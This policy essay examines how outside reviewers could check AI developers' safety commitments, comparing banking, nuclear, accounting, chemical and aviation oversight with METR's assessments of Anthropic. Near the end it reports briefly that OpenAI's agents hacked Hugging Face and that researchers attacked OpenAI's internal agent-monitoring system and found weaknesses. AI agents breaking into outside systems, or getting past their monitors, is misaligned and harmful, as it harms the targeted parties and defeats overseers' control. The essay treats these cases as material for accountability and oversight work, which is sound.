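A cut-off date works differently for conduct than for rules. When Basel's assessors accept a late amendment, they credit a country for better rules, which are what they assess. A reviewer of a developer's conduct should instead judge each decision against the version of the developer's commitments in force that day. If a company releases a model in March and loosens the relevant promise in April, the March text applies. The cut-off date only determines which decisions and documents belong in this year's report.

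In a 2024 review of its own first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial and the company deserves credit for reporting it, but a reviewer who applied the new text to the old conduct would have found no deviation.

Developers can make a reviewer's job easier by keeping old wording public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps a goal as the company set it in February 2026, with its target date, next to the news that the company achieved it in October. Freezing versions still has drawbacks. A reviewer in 2026 would have had to match each of Anthropic's decisions to one of several texts, and might have criticised the company under wording it had since improved.

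It also would not stop a developer from loosening a promise the day before a release. A notice period would help. Stricter wording could apply at once, while looser wording would take effect only after, say, 90 days. The reviewer could allow exceptions for genuine mistakes, as long as it published each exception.

### Someone to rule on meaning

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means. An outside panel could do this for all developers. A company unsure what its policy required would ask before release, and the panel would answer within a fixed time and publish as much of its answer as it safely could. If the company did not ask, the reviewer would adopt the stricter of two reasonable readings, much as courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Under this system, OpenAI could have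 sought a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex, amended its framework in advance or added the safeguards.

Rulings would delay some releases, and the panel would need technical experts and sometimes confidential data. It could not bind a court that had to apply California's law. Companies might also promise less, which is another reason to have a common minimum. To be fair to companies, the panel should apply a truly unexpected reading only to later decisions. Basel similarly does not allow its published answers to questions to be the sole basis for finding a deviation.

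### Reporting when a promise gets weaker

A reviewer should publish one finding on changes to the text and a separate one on whether the company kept to it. The information for the first often exists already. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The table shows what a finding on changes might look like for some of Anthropic's amendments.

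| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development or release | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (2.2) | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors (3.0) | Weaker |
| Public reporting | No regular report on overall risk (2.2) | A report every three to six months (3.0) | Stronger |
| Outside reviewers | Company chooses them after consulting its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (3.0) | The trust must approve them and can request a review (3.2) | Stronger |
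| Staff access to fully unredacted risk reports | All staff with regular clearance (3.0) | At least 200 employees (3.4) | Weaker |
| Threshold for automated research | Two years of progress in one (3.0) | Not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing (3.4) | Narrower, perhaps as first intended |

The reviewer should not offset these changes against each other. Under Basel's rules, strictness in one area does not make up for a deviation in another. Likewise, more frequent reports do not replace a promise to stop. A weaker commitment is not necessarily wrong, however. Anthropic restricted access to the unredacted reports because some information in them was highly sensitive, and the reviewer should print that reason beside the change in the finding.

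### Ambitious promises and outdated tests

Developers could object that this punishes the ones that promise most. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for weakening a pledge that some of its competitors had never made. If reviewers record every retreat, the safest course is to promise little from the start. The common minimum answers part of this objection, because a company with an empty framework would not meet that minimum. Reviewers could also list promises above the minimum separately, to show that a company that kept eight of ten extra promises did more than one that made none. And a company could label something a goal rather than a commitment, as Anthropic does in its roadmap, provided it chooses the label before it knows the result.

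Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy. According to Gallagher, he thought the old text created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements. Still, a strict promise can distort the evidence it depends on, and clearer wording alone won't prevent that if the company does the measuring.

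Some parts of the text can also go out of date faster than others. A duty to test before every release whether a model helps with biological weapons could last for years, while a particular set of questions may be useless once every new model can answer them. The reviewer can fix the duty for the whole period and let the developer replace the test, provided that the developer announces the new test before seeing the model's results and explains why it is at least as demanding. Stricter wording would apply at once, so OpenAI could still have introduced its stricter monitoring in August without waiting.

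## Choosing who carries out the review

Even a precise commitment does little good if the person who checks it wants the company to pass. The Basel Committee can draw independent assessors from dozens of authorities. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and many of the people who understand their work in detail work or used to work at one of them, or own shares in one. Other industries have also had to find assessors for individual companies. Nuclear operators and accountants reviewed one another, chemical companies assessed themselves, airlines hired accredited auditors, and Congress eventually created a public inspector for American accounting firms.

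### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The arrangement is unusual, according to an account from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, because the industry oversees INPO but has given it the authority to press any member to change. Utility executives make up INPO's board. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, adds other points of view.

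About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each site. They watch control-room crews and maintenance work, interview staff and compare what they find with INPO's performance criteria. If a plant falls far enough short of the criteria, INPO writes up an area for improvement, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026). Between visits, INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's power output, and operators can compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

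INPO also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings and reports from the public, but the chief executives of the member companies hear the ratings at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a bad rating has to face colleagues who know about it and whose companies could have to help pay for an accident there. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any American plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

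The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than…*, a blog post scathing about the NRC, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which makes membership compulsory in practice.

INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that INPO had twice revealed its assessment to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Without the NRC's intervention, INPO could be slow to get results. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed until the NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's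 leaders soon left.

American plants have become safer and more reliable, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits several causes together, including the utilities' own safety culture, INPO and a strong regulator. Every American operator belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC, so there are no similar plants with only one of the two to compare them with.

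The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded by operators in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work worldwide. It also sends visiting teams and keeps their reports confidential, but it has no worldwide regulator to turn to. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member before the 2011 accident there, but WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant, not on whether its design could withstand a disaster such as a large tsunami. Expert reviewers can evidently miss a fatal weakness if it is outside their remit. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to have reviews at least every four years and to include design and emergency planning.

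### Accountants who chose their own reviewers

American accounting firms also reviewed one another, and their reviews are easier to study than INPO's because the results for firms that audited listed companies were public. The profession's national body, the AICPA, began the programme in 1977 and made reviews compulsory for its member firms about a decade later, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), which covers 47 studies. Every three years, other accountants examined a firm's quality controls and a sample of its files. The firm could ask the AICPA to assemble the review team, arrange the review through an association of firms, or choose another firm itself.

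For *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the reviewed firm had chosen another firm to review it. Reviewers gave an unmodified opinion, meaning that they found no serious weakness, in 95.9% of cases, but just over half of these opinions mentioned at least one lesser weakness.

Clients seem to have learned something from the opinions. In the year after a review, firms with no reported weakness gained 3.5% more clients on average, while firms with one of the two worst opinions lost 6.8% of theirs. Hilary and Lennox did not find this pattern in the year before the review, so clients were probably not just leaving firms that already had a bad reputation. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had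 accused of issuing misleading accounts.

The reviews failed for the largest firms. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom, an unmodified opinion as the Enron scandal was breaking. CMA Australia's *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog* cites a Senate committee's finding that no major accounting firm had received an adverse or qualified review in 25 years. Hundreds of small firms could review one another without expecting to meet again, but the largest firms had almost no one big enough to review them except each other. That may be why only the reviews of small firms were informative.

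Hilary and Lennox also tested whether competitors were harsher reviewers. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were close together, using limits of 50 and 150 miles. Competitors gave significantly worse opinions on either definition. They suspected that clean opinions from other reviewers had misled some clients, but competitors may also have been too harsh. Teams that the AICPA chose were stricter too, although there were only 14 such reviews.

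Firms could influence their results in other ways. Studies that Löhlein reviewed found that firms got better opinions when they chose the reviewer and were more likely to change reviewers after a bad opinion. In one survey, almost half the firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had chosen which audits the reviewer would see. The AICPA banned reciprocal reviews, and Hilary and Lennox found none, but firms could still look for a lenient reviewer.

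### The chemical industry's promise to improve

Chemical companies had even more freedom. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations tend to impose codes of conduct on their members when the public considers an industry unsafe or unable to control itself. The American chemical industry had that reputation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

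The codes required companies to make an effort but not to achieve specific results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount and the method, much as an AI developer chooses its own risk thresholds. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

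King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers gave dangerous chemicals more weight, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured the difference:

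relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than similar ones. The researchers averaged these scores for each company, giving larger facilities more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than similar companies to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test used less information, because it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but they don't suggest that it made members improve faster.

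The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after Responsible Care began, but almost all of the speed-up was among non-members. One explanation is that the programme drew public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study did not cover accidents, which some of the codes were meant to prevent.

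King and Lenox thought companies had used membership as cover, and that such a programme needs penalties from informed outsiders. INPO had the NRC's backing, but the chemical association had little power of its own, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The 2000 results therefore describe Responsible Care before it had outside checks.

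### Airlines and the states that oversee them

Aviation is the closest parallel to the contrast between Basel and AI because it has separate reviews for countries and companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits countries. IATA, the airlines' trade association, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) of individual airlines.

ICAO has conducted compulsory audits of states since 1999. Its teams examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, trained inspectors and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines. They therefore assess the quality of supervision, which Basel's RCAP assessors leave out. ICAO publishes scores for each country and flags serious concerns. It cannot close an airline, but other countries can refuse the airline's flights.

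The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) covers how one airline manages matters such as flight operations, maintenance and cabin safety. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) launched it in 2003, partly because airlines that sold seats on each other's flights were carrying out many overlapping audits. Under the original model, the airline chose and paid an audit company from IATA's accredited list, and needed a new audit every two years. Airlines must pass to remain IATA members. The public can see which airlines are on the IOSA register, but each airline decides which other airlines may read its report.

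In 2015 ICAO flagged a serious concern about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, although the national carrier, Thai Airways, was on the IOSA register at the time. Thailand then set up a new regulator, which recertified the airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in 2017. ICAO audits how countries regulate airlines, while IOSA audits the airlines themselves, so Thai Airways could pass IOSA's audit even though its regulator had failed ICAO's. An AI policy that reviewed only governments, or only companies, would likewise leave the other unchecked.

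IATA often reports that airlines on its register have fewer accidents per flight than others. This is weak evidence that the audits work, because well-run airlines find it easier to pass and have more reason to apply. The demand for the audits may be a more useful model for AI. Airlines want a partner to be on the register before they put passengers on its planes, so an airline that refuses an audit can lose business. Large customers of AI developers could ask for similar audits.

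### Public inspectors for accounting firms

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress replaced peer review for the auditors of listed companies with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which it created in 2002. The PCAOB's own employees inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. The PCAOB is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, most of which comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. An audit firm therefore cannot choose its inspector or threaten to stop paying.

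The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection of a listed company's auditor, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). In September 2026, it released withheld parts of two earlier reports because the firms had not done enough to fix the problems. This policy gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but clients may not hear about a serious weakness for a year.

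Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. All of these auditors were supposed to accept inspection by the PCAOB, but some foreign governments refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive or had weak internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, so the inspections probably caused the later differences. The comparison is imperfect because governments that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

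DeFond and Lennox studied US auditors in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* From 2009 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on clients' internal controls. Audit firms with more reported deficiencies responded by issuing more negative opinions, including to clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong. They also charged higher fees, which suggests they did more work.

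Löhlein describes a common view that the move to public inspection gained independence but lost expertise. In one study, most of the experienced partners interviewed said that PCAOB inspectors understood their firms' methods less well than the firms' internal reviewers did. Partners have a reason to say so, but inspectors also overlooked the riskiest part of an audit in some cases. The old peer reviews remained useful too. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB had used them to decide which firms to inspect first.

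Clients also reacted less to the new reports. Lennox and Pittman found no link between early PCAOB reports and the number of clients a firm gained or lost, although there had been one for peer review reports. CFO magazine pointed out that the PCAOB, unlike the peer reviewers, does not give each firm an overall opinion. Evidently, a reviewer's independence does not guarantee that people will find its reports useful.

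### A public inspector under political pressure

The PCAOB's recent history shows that an inspector can be independent of companies and still depend on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC's chair forced out the PCAOB's chair that July. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC replaced most of the board the following January and appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, to lead it. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, the SEC's chair, Atkins (2026), called this an initial step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission.

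In August 2026 the PCAOB published inspection results for the four largest audit firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

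George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, was sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the firms had kept improving at their earlier pace. The inspectors had examined 64 audits at each firm, too many for chance to be a likely explanation. But the PCAOB selects most audits by risk, so a change in how it selected them could also have lowered the rate.

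Kramer suspected that the PCAOB had removed some of its inspectors' findings after firms complained, but acknowledged that this was speculation. The law keeps drafts and objections confidential. He also noted that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked for Ernst & Young, and that nobody had said publicly whether they had stayed out of decisions about the firm. They may have done so, and a public register of recusals would have shown whether they did without revealing anything about the inspection.

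The PCAOB remains active but is changing. Its chair, Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could allow more inspections but would make inspectors more reliant on the firms. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported plans to close the office that represented investors. In November the PCAOB created five new enforcement units, including one for the global networks of large firms (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026).

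### Who pays and who chooses

The table compares the schemes. An assessor's profession seems to matter less than whether the company under review can choose, pay or replace the assessor, and whether anyone can act on the findings.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | What the public sees | Evidence of its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Member utilities | INPO | Almost nothing about single plants | Plants improved, but the NRC also supervised them |
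| Accounting peer review | Reviewed firm | Usually the reviewed firm | An opinion on each firm with listed clients | Informative for clients, but missed Arthur Andersen |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Member companies | Nobody; companies assessed themselves | Who is a member | No sign of faster improvement |
| IOSA, original model | Airline | Airline, from an accredited list | Which airlines are on the register | Fewer accidents, but safer airlines may be likelier to join |
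| ICAO audits | Member states | ICAO | Scores and serious concerns for each state | Thailand replaced its regulator |
| PCAOB | Mainly listed companies, through a compulsory fee | PCAOB | A report on each firm, without most criticisms of quality controls | Better audits in controlled comparisons |

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this view. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly selected group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which change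 mattered most, because the researchers made several at once.

In Illinois, an AI auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants the developer to rehire them next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this problem without employing auditors itself by accrediting several firms, assigning them to developers, and charging the developers a standard fee.

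### Competitors as reviewers of AI developers

Peer review worked best in the nuclear industry, where reviewers had little to gain from another plant's failure. American utilities in INPO's early years mostly had their own territories and regulated prices, so a bad rating for one did not win customers for another. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers. If a review delayed one company's model by a month, its competitors could earn more money, so a reviewer from a competitor would have a reason to exaggerate a fault or leak it.

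The opposite danger is leniency. There are so few developers that a reviewer's employer can expect to be reviewed by the same small group before long. Banning reciprocal reviews would not solve this, because if company A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, each still has an interest in low standards. All of them may also want to persuade governments that the industry needs no further regulation.

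Reviewers from competing developers might overlook a weakness that all the developers share, such as poor tests for deception, but be severe about a fault at only one company. These biases would not cancel out, because the published findings would look tough but leave out the industry's most common problems.

Competition law makes peer review harder still. A thorough reviewer might learn when a company plans to release a model, what the model can do and which safeguards are delaying the release. Competitors who share this information could be accused of collusion, especially if they then agree that one of them should delay a release. A neutral body could keep these details from the other companies, or legislators could create an exemption for safety. The exemption would have to be narrow, because companies could also use safety as an excuse to slow down a new competitor.

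Trade secrets are a more practical obstacle. A visiting nuclear engineer may learn a better way to organise repairs, and the host loses little by sharing it. An AI researcher who sees how a competitor trains its models could learn something worth billions, and would still know it after returning to work. A confidentiality agreement would help only if the competitor could prove that the researcher had used the information. Developers would therefore want to hide the material a reviewer most needs, and trade secrecy would give them a good excuse.

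### What peers know

Even so, people who build advanced models have knowledge that an ordinary auditor lacks. They know which tests are easy to pass, which shortcuts tired teams take before a release, and what to ask when an answer sounds too neat. An engineer may also be more willing to admit a mistake to someone who has made the same one. INPO relies on both advantages, and complaints about PCAOB inspectors suggest that a public body's reviews can suffer without them.

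AI developers have already reviewed each other in a limited way. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and that August each published criticisms of the other's models. This shows that competitors can cooperate and still criticize each other publicly. But both companies had agreed to take part, each chose its own tests, and they examined models rather than whether the other company had kept its commitments. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

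Current employees of AI developers could help with a review without judging a competitor. They could suggest tests, train assessors and explain technical points in general terms. People with no stake in the result would examine the confidential evidence and make the findings. Developers could also discuss accidents and near misses in private, as nuclear operators do. Those discussions should be separate from the review, because engineers will be less frank if their admissions can become findings against their employer.

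The assessors would still need expertise, and few people have it. Some of them work at universities or at nonprofits such as METR. Former employees of developers are another obvious source. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can attract such people even if it cannot match their old salaries. But a former employee may own shares in a developer, have friends there, or hope to go back.

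A reviewing body could require assessors to sell their shares in any developer, bar them from reviewing a former employer for, say, two years, and bar them from joining a company for a year after reviewing it. It could also publish each assessor's past employers and recusals, which would have helped the PCAOB. Strict rules will put off some good candidates, especially those who would have to give up valuable shares or a likely job. A body that cannot find enough people might relax the rule on former employers for technical advisers before assessors, because only assessors decide the findings.

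## Getting evidence from inside a developer

RCAP's assessors can do most of their work from published law, since a government could hardly bind its banks with secret rules. A developer's safety framework is usually public too, but it only describes what the company intends to do. The evidence of what the company did is in test results, release decisions and staff messages, which outsiders cannot read without the company's permission or a legal power such as the European Commission's.

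Some developers have begun to give that permission. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. What they could and couldn't publish is the best evidence so far of how much a voluntary arrangement can reveal.

### Which promise needs which evidence

| Evidence | A promise it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish a framework and explain changes to it | Whether the company follows it |
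| Staff interviews | Give safety staff clear roles and enough authority | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Internal logs and records | Test every model before release | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Access to models | Keep a model's abilities below a threshold | What the company knew when it released the model |
| Security inspection | Protect model weights from theft | Weaknesses that appear after the visit |

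Scorecards built on public documents can use only the first row of the table. Checking whether a company kept its promise not to release a model above its own danger threshold requires most of the rows. A reviewer would read the version of the framework in force when the model was released, find the dated test results in the company's records, rerun some tests on the same version of the model, and ask the people involved whether anybody had objected. Without the records, a good result on the rerun would show that the model was below the threshold, but not that the company had checked before release.

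Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In her view, companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe. It has much less force against checking whether a company finished a promised test before a release, so a new review should probably start with promises of that kind.

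### From confidential pilots to an office at Anthropic

The public learned very little from METR's early work with developers. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, its pilots with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and it did not want people to think it had audited the models.

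The terms had improved by October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. But it warned that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

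METR was more critical that May. It did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. The risk report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. In its updated review, METR (2026) noted that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

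The assessment that METR published in November went much further. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears directly on one of the thresholds in the company's policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

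Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026).

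### What METR concluded

METR's main calculation compares two rates of progress:

acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

The score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

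Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated the boost to their own work at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A boost to staff members' own work also differs from the pace of model improvement, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

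Access mattered most when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa considers this gap the most important point. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but a reviewer who had only that sentence would have had no reason to ask how close to 2 Anthropic's estimate was.

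Even with the private evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It disagreed mainly about whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. An assessor who reports both agreement and disagreement is more believable than one who only finds fault.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment describes what is missing, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

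Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the assessment was worth having even with them. He also suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

The reason is plausible, since publishing any ways Anthropic has found to speed up research could help less careful competitors. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding nearly anything valuable about how it trains its models, including facts that would embarrass it, and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides such facts. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that criticising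 redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor that doesn't criticise redactions may therefore think they are fair, or may want to keep its access.

METR has also published assessments with few important redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference in redactions, since the speed of a company's research is closer to its trade secrets than the way it supervises its agents. The pilot also shows that one assessor can get evidence from inside four competitors over the same period, which a comparable review would need.

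Readers of a redacted report can at least see that something is missing. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. It disclosed the change, but if it had been unable to, nobody outside would have known that the check was planned. Losing the check matters to a reviewer of the Seoul commitments because the division of computing power is one of the few measurable signs of whether a company devotes adequate resources to safety.

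### After the break-in at OpenAI

An assessor can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In August 2026 METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together when they hacked Hugging Face. In late July it had outlined the questions an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

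An incident gives the investigator a known event and a date, so it is clearer which records to ask for. Incidents are weak evidence of how often a company breaks its commitments, since somebody had to notice each one first. A company with poor monitoring might have fewer known incidents than a careful one.

Outside researchers can test a developer's monitoring directly. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. Unless assessors check again after a review, the public cannot confirm that the developer made the repairs it promised.

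### How developers see outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes three jobs for outsiders. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, asking whether the tests measure the right thing, or reviewing the reasoning that led from the results to the decision. In robustness assessments, they use their own methods, such as trying to defeat a model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

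Confirmation comes closest to a review of commitments, because the assessor may check whether a developer's tests met its own internal requirements. But the report does not cover regulatory compliance or broader auditing. It also assumes that the developer decides when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", with particular protection for training data and model weights.

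That rule suits a biologist who has come to check one test. A reviewer looking for a broken promise doesn't know in advance which document will reveal it, and a company that chooses the minimum will tend to choose documents that support its account. The Forum concedes that written documentation describes how safeguards are meant to work, not how they work in practice, and that a review of documents may miss later changes. Both points are good reasons to ask for wider access, including to logs.

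The developers have a stronger argument about comparability. The Forum observes that there are no technical standards for testing the most dangerous capabilities, so assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare. Banks' own estimates of risk were similarly hard to compare.

### The same borrowers at 32 banks

Large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much they would lose if it did. These estimates determine their risk-weighted assets, so a bank with optimistic models needs less capital. By 2013 investors had begun to doubt the resulting figures. Two banks could report very different risk weights, and an outsider couldn't tell whether one had safer customers or a more optimistic model.

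The Basel Committee's study of July 2013 removed the first explanation by giving 32 large international banks a common set of borrowers, consisting of governments, other banks and big companies. Each bank returned the estimates that its own models produced. The Committee then worked out how a bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median bank's estimates for such borrowers:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

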